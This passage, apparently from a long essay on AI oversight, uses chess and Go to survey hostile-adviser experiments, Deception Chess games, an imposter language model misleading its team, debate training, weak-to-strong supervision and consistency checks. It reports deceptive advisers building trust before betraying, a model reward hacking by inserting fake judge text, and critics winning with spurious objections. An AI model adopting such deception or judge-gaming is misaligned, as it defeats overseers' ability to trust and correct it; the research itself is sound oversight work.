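(chance alone − chance with hostile adviser) ÷ (chance with honest adviser − chance with hostile adviser),

which is 0.40 ÷ 0.85, or 47 percent. If she can veto enough bad moves to win 30 percent of her games with the hostile adviser, the threshold falls to 0.20 ÷ 0.65, or 31 percent. But a suspicious player also vetoes good moves. If that lowers her chance with the honest adviser from 95 to 75 percent, the threshold goes back up to 44 percent, and nearly all the benefit of her vetoes is gone.

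The threshold also depends on how much the player has to lose. In the 2020 preprint of their proposal, Miller and colleagues give the example of a prize behind one of N doors. A player who can't judge the advice at all should still follow it if the chance that it is honest exceeds 1/N, her chance of guessing right. A chess player in a nearly lost position likewise has little to lose by following advice. The researchers can't infer from her willingness to follow it that she can judge it, so they would record how she rated her chances each time she changed her move.

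A few moves of advice can change the result of a game. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a strong engine chose a few moves for a weaker one. One well-timed move raised the weaker engine's average score from 0.51 to as much as 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. The study tested only helpful moves, but if one bad move can do similar damage, a hostile adviser could harm the player while giving honest advice for almost the entire game, so a record of good advice would be weak evidence that the adviser means well.

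### The Deception Chess games

In 2023, members of the forum LessWrong tried a version of this with people as advisers. Each player had three advisers, one honest and two deceptive, and discussed the moves with them in an online chat. *Deception Chess* (2023), by the organiser, Zane, describes the first game. A second followed with different people:

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | About 800–900 on the US Chess scale | New to chess |
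| Advisers | About 1500–1600 on the US Chess scale | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, which Zane put at 1200–1300 on the US Chess scale | Komodo 10, officially 1400 on Chess.com but probably weaker |
| Time limit | 3 hours (about 2.5 used) | 3 hours (a little over 2 used) |
| Result | The player won | The player lost |
| Player's view of the advisers | 70% confident that a deceptive adviser was the honest one | Identified both deceptive advisers |

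One player won despite misjudging his advisers, while the other judged his correctly and lost. The winner says he focused on judging moves rather than people. He avoided anything that looked risky and took agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal. He found it much easier to choose between recommended moves than to think of good ones himself. Under the Elo formula, a player with his rating would score only about 5 to 15 percent against that opponent without advice, so the advice probably helped him overall, even though most of his advisers wanted him to lose.

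The deceptive advisers did badly that day. One planned to be almost entirely honest, build trust and betray the player later, which is the risk Miller and colleagues had described, but the opponent's position collapsed before he got the chance. At move 21, the honest adviser supported an aggressive queen move. The same deceptive adviser warned that the queen might get trapped and that the suggestion was probably a plot. He thought he was inventing the danger, but it was real, so his warning saved the player from a serious mistake and earned the player's trust.

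At move 30, by contrast, the honest adviser recommended giving up a pawn to reach an endgame he thought was winning, and everyone else was suspicious. He wondered afterwards whether he should have kept suspicious-looking moves to himself, even when he believed in them. Doing so would be the compromise Miller and colleagues expect of an honest adviser.

In the second game, the beginner captured a rook with a knight and left his queen to be taken. A deceptive adviser had suggested the capture, and the honest one insisted that it was a horrible blunder. The player was hurrying because he feared running out of time. He had also misunderstood chess notation at least once and didn't know that two of his advisers were lying. After the game, he said he was sure that the adviser who suggested the capture was a liar, but he didn't say when he had become sure. When he learned that there was a second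 liar, he picked him out with 90 percent confidence.

Zane took the first game as a hopeful sign, but doubted that the result would hold for a larger gap in skill or for an AI that doesn't correct other people's mistakes by accident. The second game worried him more. The advisers could hardly discuss lines longer than a move or two with a beginner, so they argued from general principles, and the honest one struggled to argue more convincingly than the liars. One commenter concluded that debate won't work as a safety method because both sides can appeal to general rules, while the right move depends on details that the weaker party can't judge.

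People disagreed more sharply about the confusion over notation. Zane considered it a flaw in the experiment, and another commenter pointed out that a beginner who keeps misreading moves would lose with honest advisers too. A third replied that people who rely on AI advice will also be confused and short of time, and that a good adviser has to anticipate this. Both views are reasonable, but they concern different questions. Confusion over notation spoils a test of whether people can detect lies, but it belongs in a test of whether expert advice can help a non-expert with a difficult task. Playing the same games with three honest advisers would separate the effect of confusion from that of deception. Games without any advisers would show how much the player gained or lost from having them.

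Neither comparison happened, because Zane never organised a third game. The skill levels of the player, the advisers and the opponent all changed between the two games, so the results can't show that a wider skill gap helps liars. They do show that judging the moves and judging the advisers are separate abilities, and that a player may succeed at only one.

### Written arguments about a position

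Richard Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, put a similar challenge to readers. He wrote arguments for two imaginary AIs, one truthful and one deceptive, that recommended different moves in the same position. In the first position, three of the five readers who answered chose the deceptive AI's move, including the strongest player to respond, who was rated 2100 on the US Chess scale. This is weak evidence about deception, however, because both moves left Black better and the difference between them was small. One reader chose correctly partly because the other move looked more human and he guessed that Willis had found the better one with an engine.

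The second position was a fairer test. The truthful AI's move gave White an advantage of about two pawns, and the deceptive AI's move left White about two pawns behind. Readers could also ask questions, and one who cross-examined both AIs at length ended up 75 percent confident in the deceptive one.

The deceptive AI had claimed that if Black answered its move with a certain pawn capture, White would win material by force. That was true, but Black would still have the better game. The truthful AI had said, in answer to another question, that after a different first move the same series of captures wins material but leaves Black slightly better. The reader never asked it whether this was also the case here. He had concentrated on other lines and accepted this one because he could see White coming out ahead in material. He later said he would never have found the refutation in a real game.

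This example involved only one reader, and Willis wrote both sides himself, so neither AI had an independent opponent looking for its lies. The mistake still shows how a true statement can mislead someone who checks it. The reader checked whether White won material but not whether that mattered. Tools that check the claims in chess commentary have the same weakness.

### Players who ignore good advice

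Players face obstacles besides the fear of being deceived. *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 102 tournament players in Lebanon. For each chess position, players chose one of four evaluations: a slight or large advantage for White or for Black. They then saw an adviser's answers and could change their own. Engine evaluations served as the correct answers. One adviser, an International Master rated 2335, was right 75 percent of the time. The other, an unrated casual player, was right 15 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

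The stronger adviser helped, but far less than he could have. The lower-rated half of the players improved from 33 to 43 percent correct, and the higher-rated half from 41 to 51 percent. If they had followed the adviser whenever he was more likely than they were to be right, the lower-rated half would have scored another 30 percentage points and the higher-rated half another 22. Even players who knew the advice came from someone rated 2335 kept their own answer about half the time when they disagreed with him.

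Other players knew only that the adviser was equally likely to be the master or the casual player. Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that these players could tell good advice from bad. By the threshold formula, copying the adviser blindly would have helped the lower-rated half if the chance of having the master was above 27 percent, and the higher-rated half if it was above 45 percent. The chance was 50 percent, but when they disagreed with the adviser, the lower-rated players kept their own answer 64 percent of the time and the higher-rated players 80 percent. This hurt their results, though it wasn't necessarily foolish, because they didn't know how accurate each adviser was.

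The weak adviser in this study was incompetent, not hostile, and neither adviser gave reasons. A deceptive adviser would choose more tempting wrong answers, and an honest expert might persuade more people by explaining its answers. The players also had to answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them more attached to their first choice. Miller and colleagues' design also has players answer first, so it might make trained or human players look more resistant to advice than they would be if they saw it before answering.

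*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) found even stronger resistance when the adviser was an AI. Participants played Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and then all move their armies at once. Experienced players accepted only 6.4 percent of the recommended moves and 3.4 percent of the recommended messages. Novices followed the advice more often and did better with it.

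In these experiments, skilled people lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. This could change if the adviser were trying to deceive them.

### A liar among language models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained the pair of chess advisers that Miller and colleagues proposed, or repeated Deception Chess with more people. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, notes that research on how people rely on advice is less developed for chess programs.

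The closest experiment replaces the people with language models. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, had four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro play as a team against Stockfish, limited to 2200 Elo. On each turn the models discussed four candidate moves of different quality and then voted. In some games, one of them was an imposter that argued for a weak move. The imposter's strategy came from an automated search, and later strategies did more damage than early ones. In some games the researchers also warned the models that an imposter might be present. These are the team's median advantages at the end of the game, in centipawns:

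| | No imposter | Early imposter | Later imposter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | +198 | −116 | −284.5 |
| Warning | +46.5 | +72 | +145 |

A weak but honest team member lowered the result only to +91, so most of the damage came from deception rather than bad chess. The warning helped a lot when there was an imposter but hurt a lot when there wasn't one. The models accused each other, and some concluded that they must be the imposter. If we treat the medians as averages, the warning improves the expected result when the chance of an imposter is above 45 percent for the early strategies and above 26 percent for the later ones.

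These thresholds are very rough because each figure comes from only 20 games. The warned team did better with an imposter than without one, and best against the more dangerous kind. Le Mercier and colleagues think the models cooperate better when they can agree on whom to blame. Chance could also explain some of the improvement.

Gemini missed 61 percent of the imposters even as an outside judge that read the whole discussion, mostly because it classified anyone who sounded sincere in arguing for a plausible move as honest. A small model trained on labelled examples did better. When it could silently expel a suspect for the rest of the game, the team finished at +262. But detection was easier in those games because the imposter was the same team member throughout, whereas in the other games a new one was drawn each turn. When the researchers instead showed the detector's suspicions to the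 team, the team finished at only +30.5.

Reporting that no player looked suspicious could also do harm. In games without an imposter, a model that had recommended the best move against the majority gave it up 31 percent of the time. The figure rose to 85 percent when the detector reported that nobody looked suspicious. Some models had treated evidence that the others were honest as evidence that they were competent.

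The imposter was no stronger than the rest of the team, so the experiment doesn't test advice from a stronger adviser. It suggests that players struggle to recognise a liar from arguments alone even when the liar is their equal, and a stronger liar would presumably be harder to catch.

### Debate as a way to use a second adviser

Miller and colleagues also suggest letting the honest and hostile advisers argue in front of the player. This resembles debate, an oversight method proposed by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which was more truthful and useful. Training rewards the winner. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

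A novice Go player can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good. But she can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, ask the first copy to respond, and continue until the game ends. Then she only has to count the score.

The theory behind debate explains why a short argument can settle a large question. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six. The judge can check whether one number is prime but doesn't have time to check them all.

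1. Alice has to divide her count between the two halves. She says four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16.
2. Bob disputes the second half. Alice says one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16.
3. Bob disputes 13 to 16. Alice says one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16.
4. Bob disputes 15 to 16. Alice has to name a number and says 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

If Alice's total is false, her total for at least one half of the numbers must also be false, so Bob will find the error if he always picks a half whose total is false. For a million numbers, this takes about 20 steps instead of a million checks.

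Irving and colleagues express the general idea by modelling the judge as H, a fast algorithm that answers yes or no. On its own, the judge can settle a question q only by computing H(q). If an AI may offer evidence x, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x for which H(q, x) is yes". Adding an opponent extends this to "there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) is yes", and each further move adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough rounds and perfect debaters, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

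"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A simple classifier that saw only six pixels of each image was right 59.4 percent of the time. When two debating AIs chose which pixels to reveal, it was right 88.9 percent of the time. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. Similarly, a chess adviser can't fake the position, because the judge can see the board.

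The Go example relies on the second copy of the program to find the refutation, but both copies have the same blind spots, a weakness that became clear later. A novice who let KataGo debate itself over the ring position that Wang and colleagues set up by hand would often have reached the wrong verdict, even though neither copy was dishonest.

### What the 2026 debate experiments found

Three groups tested debate in 2026 on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. One language model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker one judged.

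In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) didn't train any models, and compared debate with letting the proposer defend its answer unopposed. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training with less compute by sampling many answers and criticisms and selecting the ones that did best with the judge.

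| | Effect of adding a critic | Effect of a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Best accuracy 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic | Helped only when the judge was weakened |
| Elasky and colleagues | Judge's score rose 7 to 16 points for three pairs of models, unchanged for two | None |
| Arcadia Alignment | Usually more accurate answers | Helped on programming and visual puzzles, hurt on formal proofs |

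All three found that one round of criticism from a strong model can help a weaker judge. They agree much less about longer debates, although in theory debate gets its power from having many rounds. Arcadia Alignment found no measurable benefit from selecting the most persuasive criticisms instead of using ordinary ones, but its main experiments used only 28 questions, too few to detect a small effect.

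In the study by Kenton and colleagues, debate's gain of two points closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers, which would have reached 77.3 percent accuracy. A more important difference appeared later in training. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval without being right. It inserted text made to look as if it came from the judge, and by 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained such text. The judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

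This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to fooling the judge by default. They point to concurrent work in which critics learned to win with spurious objections.

Elasky and colleagues found that criticism helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In one of the two pairs of models that didn't benefit, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but in 16 to 31 percent of those it reached with one. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on five pairs.

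The critic in Elasky and colleagues' study was also free to agree with the proposer. A commenter on their post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, objected that the setup is an assisted grader, not an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it isn't adversarial. The study is therefore good evidence that a second opinion helps, but not that a judge can handle an adviser who is trying to deceive her.

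Kenton and colleagues came closer to testing that. They instructed the proposer to give wrong answers, and in one version also told the critic to mislead the judge. Training on the judge's verdicts overrode the instruction to give wrong answers, and the proposer went back to solving the problems correctly. But with a weakened judge, the misleading critic kept inventing errors, and the judge kept believing it. Kenton and colleagues call these instructions a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct.

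They also trained critics separately, using the correct answers. A critic rewarded for deciding whether a solution was right learned to do so accurately, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict improved only slowly. Miller and colleagues had expected honest chess advisers to have the same difficulty, because convincing a weaker player that a move is best takes a different skill from knowing that it is.

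## Can a weaker supervisor train a stronger player or find its mistakes?

In a debate, the judge relies on a second strong AI to expose the first one's errors. A supervisor without a second AI she trusts can still train the strong system on her own imperfect answers, train it on the results of its own longer thinking, or check its answers for contradictions.

### Training on imperfect labels

Weak-to-strong generalization means that a stronger model does better than the weaker supervisor whose labels it learned from. Training pushes the stronger model to give the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones. Whether it can still outperform the supervisor depends largely on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes.

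Suppose a supervisor trains a student by labeling the best move in chess positions, and she picks the wrong move in 30 percent of them. If her mistakes are random, the student sees mostly right moves in every kind of position, and the general rule that best fits her labels is to play well. If she is wrong exactly when the right move is a sacrifice, the student can match her labels perfectly by learning to play well but never sacrifice, which leaves it no better than she is.

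Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found the same contrast on science questions. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor when it could easily reproduce the supervisor's errors, but much more accurate than the labels it was trained on when the same number of errors were random.

Their main experiments, at OpenAI, used language models in both roles:

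1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples.
3. Train a larger model on those labels. This is the student.
4. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

(student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor solves 20 percent of a set of puzzles, the student 32 percent and the ceiling model 50 percent, the PGR is 12 ÷ 30, or 0.4. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

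Burns and colleagues' chess experiment used puzzles from Lichess. Given the moves leading to a position, a model had to produce the first move of the solution. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and then labelled another 50,000 to train the student. The test used 5,000 more. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest.

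The PGR could exceed 0.4 when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor. It was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. On ordinary language tasks, the PGR rose as the student grew, and it was often above 0.5 for the largest students.

PGR falls in chess partly because larger models learn more from correct answers, which raises the ceiling. In the example above, a larger student that also scores 32 percent but has a ceiling of 70 percent would have a PGR of only 12 ÷ 50, or 0.24, although it plays no worse.

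Burns and colleagues don't settle why larger students didn't score higher. Larger students can't simply have copied their supervisors more closely, because they agreed with those supervisors less often than smaller students did.

Students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors sometimes scored lower on the puzzles than models of the same size with no training beyond pretraining. Those models could already solve some puzzles because their pretraining data included chess games, all between players rated at least 1800. PGR doesn't show this decline because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with what the student could already do.

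Correct labels aren't enough either if they cover only easy puzzles. A human supervisor might be reliable only on easy positions, so Burns and colleagues also trained models on correct answers to puzzles below a difficulty cutoff, which they set between 800 and 1300 Elo. These models improved on average, often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than untrained models and sometimes slightly worse.

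Taking smaller steps did help in chess. The smallest model supervised a slightly larger one, which then labelled 50,000 new puzzles to train the next, and the chain passed through two intermediate sizes before reaching the final student. This raised the PGR, especially for the largest students, whose accuracy no longer levelled off. The same procedure brought only small gains on language tasks and none in predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer.

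### Learning which labels to trust

A supervisor could also discard the labels she is least sure of. Burns and colleagues tried this by keeping only the labels in which the weak model had most confidence, but it helped only when the labels were very poor. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, had more success by looking inside the weak model, which they call the teacher:

1. The teacher answers puzzles with known solutions.
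2. A small network, the trust function, learns to predict from the teacher's activations at the end of each answer whether the answer is right.
3. The teacher labels a large set of new puzzles, and the trust function scores every label.
4. The student trains on the 50,000 puzzles whose labels scored highest.

The trust function works much like a probe, but it looks for signs that the teacher is right instead of a chess concept.

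The teachers were the smallest models in two open families, OLMo2 and Qwen3. After brief training on how to answer, they solved 28.5 and 6.9 percent of Lichess puzzles. Among the labels that the trust function kept, about 93 and 95 percent were right. These are the percentages of test puzzles that the larger students solved. The last column applies the PGR formula to those scores:

| Student | Trained on random weak labels | Trained on trusted weak labels | Trained on correct labels | PGR with trusted labels |
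|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 7 billion parameters | 37.0 | 41.2 | 52.9 | 0.52 |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 22.1 | 25.4 | 23.0 | 1.15 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 27.0 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 33.7 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 1.13 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report recovering 78 and 76 percent of the improvement for the two OLMo2 students. These figures are higher than the PGR because they are measured from zero instead of from the teacher's score.

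The PGR is above 1 mostly because of how the training puzzles were chosen, not because a weak teacher's labels are better than the correct answers. The students with correct labels trained on random puzzles, while those with the teacher's labels trained on selected ones. When the largest Qwen3 student trained on the selected puzzles with correct answers, it scored 43.6 percent, almost the same as with the teacher's labels.

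The trust function tends to pick easier puzzles, but that explains only part of the gain. Random weak labels on puzzles of matching difficulty helped the two smaller Qwen3 students but not the two larger ones. A few of the teacher's "wrong" moves were also good, and Stockfish often rated those above the move in the answer key.

The most surprising results may be in the column for random weak labels. The largest Qwen3 student scored 38.1 percent after training with a teacher that was wrong 93 percent of the time, close to the 39.9 percent it reached with correct answers. Before training, the students scored zero and often failed to write a valid move. Much of their improvement from zero therefore probably came from learning to answer in the required form, which let them use chess knowledge they already had, rather than from learning chess.

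The PGR also did not fall steadily as these students got larger, unlike in Burns and colleagues' experiments, most likely because the gaps in size were much smaller. The students also went through their labels once instead of five times, so they had less opportunity to learn the teacher's errors.

Small steps helped in both studies. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a chain of Qwen3 models, each on the trusted labels of the previous model. The largest model reached 48.2 percent, compared with 44.1 percent when it learned directly from the smallest. A chain without the trust function reached only 39.1 percent.

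The method's main weakness is that it needs correct answers to start with. The trust function scored a right label above a wrong one 84 percent of the time after training on 1,000 solved puzzles, and 96 percent after training on 50,000. But the students in the "correct labels" column also trained on 50,000 solved puzzles, so anyone who had that many could train the student on them directly.

The solved puzzles also came from the same collection as the unsolved ones, whereas a supervisor of a superhuman player would have reliable answers only for easier positions. In mathematics, the researchers did train the trust function on easier problems than it had to judge. Only about 69 percent of the labels it kept from the smallest Qwen3 teacher were right, but students trained on them still performed nearly as well as those trained on correct labels. A similar test in chess would train the trust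 function on puzzles rated below 1500 and apply it to those above 2000. A trust function trained on chess barely beat guessing on general-knowledge questions, ranking a right answer above a wrong one 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

A human supervisor would face two further obstacles. The trust function uses the teacher's activations, and nobody can read a human's activations that way. Also, a teacher that is right 6.9 percent of the time has to label about 690,000 puzzles to produce the roughly 47,600 right answers among the 50,000 selected, which is easy for a program but more than a grandmaster can do.

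In 2026, Anthropic also had AI systems research weak supervision. Their work reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 in the test setting but produced no significant gain on a production model.

### Learning from one's own longer thinking

In AlphaZero's self-play, the student is the network alone and the supervisor is the same network with search. The student learns to copy the supervisor, which is stronger only because it runs the network hundreds of times for each move.

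Anthony, Tian and Barber call this scheme expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). Its learning speed is limited by how much better the search plays than the network and by how closely the network can then copy the search.

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which Paul Christiano first posted in October 2017, uses this loop as a template for supervising AI in general. In amplification, a model answers a hard question by working on it many times, for example by splitting it into parts, answering each part and combining the results. The model is then trained to give the combined answer in one step, and the process repeats with harder questions.

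Suppose a model can add eight numbers in one step. To add 64, it adds eight groups of eight and then adds the eight results, which takes nine steps. After training, it can add 64 numbers in one step, so it can add 512 in nine. No one has to supply the answer to a sum that the model couldn't already work out.

But errors can build up in the same way. If the model gets 1 percent of its sums of eight numbers wrong and nothing catches the errors, about 9 percent of its answers for 64 numbers will be wrong. If training reproduces those errors, about half of its answers for 512 numbers will be wrong.

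AlphaZero has a safeguard against this because its games end and the rules determine who has won. In the comments on the 2019 repost of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Charlie Steiner pointed out that somebody wins a game of Go even if both players move at random, so the program always receives some signal that doesn't come from its own evaluations. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

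The search can also use the rules to compute exactly which position follows each move. A model judging whether a business plan is sound has neither kind of help. It has to guess what would happen next and whether that outcome is good. Longer thinking may still improve its answer, but it may also lead the model to build further on a mistaken assumption.

Christiano didn't propose using MCTS itself outside games, because he thought that searching for ways to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned with what people want. A commenter explained that a strong enough search will exploit any flaw in the stated goal. Christiano hoped that some other way of thinking longer could make a system more capable without changing its aims.

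If a Go program's network overrates a bad position, its search will find clever ways to reach it, which makes the program better at pursuing the wrong thing. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) points out that AlphaGo Zero also corrects such mistakes, because the positions that follow turn out worse than predicted. Training the network to copy the search then loses some accuracy, but less than the search gained. On this view, the training step in amplification can be imperfect, but it mustn't introduce errors that the next round can't correct.

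Even in Go, the rules provide less correction than Christiano's description suggests. As fig notes in *fig's shortform*, AlphaGo Zero's search relies on the network's value output to judge the positions it reaches and, contrary to Christiano's account, doesn't play games out to see who wins. So for most of a game, the network's own evaluations correct its moves, and the actual result is known only at the end. That result may not correct a misjudgement that both sides share, which may be why KataGo kept misjudging rings of stones.

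In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested amplification on algorithmic tasks without any outside reward. Amplification builds the training signal by combining solutions to easier parts of a problem. The researchers found that it could learn complex behaviour efficiently. These tasks suit the method because an algorithm already breaks a problem into steps with definite answers, so the result is weak evidence about questions that people don't know how to divide.

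### Looking for contradictions

A consistency check requires less of a supervisor than any of these methods. She only needs to recognize that two of the system's answers can't both be right, even if she doesn't know the right answer. Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup and a 40 percent chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so we know before the tournament that at least one of the numbers is wrong.

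Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to Leela with four rules that an amateur can verify:

- If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning.
- If White and Black swap positions and it becomes the other side's turn, the player to move has the same chances as before.
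- If a player has only one legal move, playing it doesn't change the evaluation.
- If the engine plays the move it considers best, the evaluation should stay about the same.

The fourth rule is slightly looser than the others because an engine becomes a little more certain as the game nears its end.

Leela ran with 400 visits, which is enough for superhuman play. Most positions came from the middle of master-level games, but the first check used generated positions with eight pieces, one more than the largest complete tablebases cover. On Leela's scale from −1 to 1, a difference of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win.

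| Check | Positions | Evaluations differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | Less than 0.01% |

Serious contradictions were rare, occurring in about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09 percent). Rotating or mirroring one position changed the estimated chance of winning by 69 percentage points. In a position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could now checkmate.

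Leela's design probably explains why some checks found more errors than others. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero on rotated and reflected Go boards, but they didn't do this for AlphaZero, because chess pawns move in only one direction. Leela follows AlphaZero, so it wasn't trained to ignore direction once the pawns are gone. Its network also receives the board from the perspective of the player to move, so swapping the sides would give it almost the same input as the original position. Passing that check is therefore weak evidence of how well Leela understands chess.

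More search reduced the contradictions, but slowly. Increasing the search from 400 to 3,200 visits cut the number found by the recommended-move check by a factor of three to seven. Without search, evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 3.2 percent of positions, about a hundred times as often as with 400 visits.

Fluri and colleagues found large contradictions in Leela's evaluations more often with a directed search than with random sampling. They started with random positions, kept those where a rotation changed the evaluation most, and altered and recombined them over up to 20 generations. With 1,600 visits, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05 percent of positions, while three runs of the directed search found them in 0.2 to 0.5 percent. The directed search found fewer small differences than random sampling did, so it is useful for uncovering the worst errors but not for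 estimating how common errors are.

They also tested Stockfish 15.1, both with its neural network and with its older handwritten evaluation. They gave the handwritten version about 50 times as much search, so that both versions played roughly as well as Leela. The handwritten version then contradicted itself less than the neural version on most checks. With equal search, it was about as inconsistent or more so. The amount of search seems to matter more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation, and an engine's consistency can't be inferred from its playing strength.

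### What a contradiction proves

Suppose an engine scores a position at 0.9 and its mirror image at 0.1. The correct value is the same for both, so at least one score is wrong by 0.4 or more. This holds however strong the engine is, even if no person or program can determine the correct value.

The contradiction gives the supervisor a reason to examine that position with more search or a different engine. It doesn't show which score is wrong. It also doesn't show that the engine would choose a bad move, since a position can have a clear best move even if the engine misjudges who is ahead.

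Passing the checks proves much less, because a check catches an error only if the error changes when the position changes in the way the check prescribes. An engine that scored every position as exactly level would pass all four. Stockfish misjudged Leela's fortress in the same way for over 100 moves, so comparing its evaluations before and after each recommended move would have revealed little.

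### The same checks on language models

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast events. The first check compared the probability of an event with the probability that it wouldn't happen, which should add up to 100 percent. The second asked the same question in different words. The third compared conditional probabilities, which have to satisfy Bayes' rule. The fourth asked for quantities that can move in only one direction, such as a world record in the 100 metres. These are the shares of questions with serious violations:

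| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite questions | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Reworded questions | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Conditional probabilities | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |
| One-way quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |

In another test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail to a suspect but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. A supervisor can see that something is wrong with these decisions without knowing who deserves bail.

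Both models date from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. The last column is of more lasting interest because it shows that asking GPT-4 to consider the opposite question nearly eliminated the contradictions this instruction targeted but didn't reduce the others. The increases in the other two rows could be due to chance, since those checks used only 104 and 51 sets of questions.

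If training works the same way, developers could teach a model to pass particular checks without making its judgement more coherent, so a supervisor who relies on consistency checks should keep some of them out of training. More consistent answers also aren't necessarily more accurate. Burns and colleagues rewarded student models for giving the same answer to reworded questions and saw no improvement on the language tasks they tested.

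## Which lessons carry over to general AI systems?

Consistency checks found errors in both a chess engine and a language model, because contradictions can be recognized the same way in both. Most of the other methods depend more heavily on features of games that much real work lacks. In games, players agree on the goal and on what counts as success, both sides see the whole board, anyone can test a move by playing on, and the engine has no aims regarding its overseer.

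### A goal that nobody disputes

The rules of chess define winning, but developers of a general AI system have to convey what they want through instructions, examples and ratings, any of which can be wrong or incomplete. This difference most limits how far the results about self-improvement carry over, because AlphaZero's training relied on the rules to correct it. It also limits the use of Schut and colleagues' method of testing a concept by teaching it to a student. Before a system could teach itself to give legal advice, somebody would have to decide what good advice is, and a mistake in that decision would affect everything the system learned.

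People can also agree on the facts and still disagree about values. If an engine and a grandmaster disagree about who is winning, at least one of them is wrong. But two doctors can accept the same forecast of a treatment's effects and still disagree about whether to give it, because one puts more weight on a longer life and the other on a more comfortable one. In such cases there is no correct answer to use as ground truth, so PGR has no ceiling to measure against.

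A supervisor often has to answer factual questions, such as whether a program has a security hole or how likely a drug is to damage the liver, before she can weigh values and decide what to do. These are also the questions on which a system is most likely to know more than she does. Games are a reasonable model of this part of her work, but they don't help decide whose preferences a system should follow.

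### Checking a move by playing on

Researchers can settle many arguments about a game by playing it thousands more times. The adversary that learned to capture KataGo's rings needed about a million games. Nobody can run a million company mergers to test whether advice to merge was good. Every result that needed many graded examples, such as the trust functions trained on thousands of solved puzzles, is therefore weaker evidence about general AI systems.

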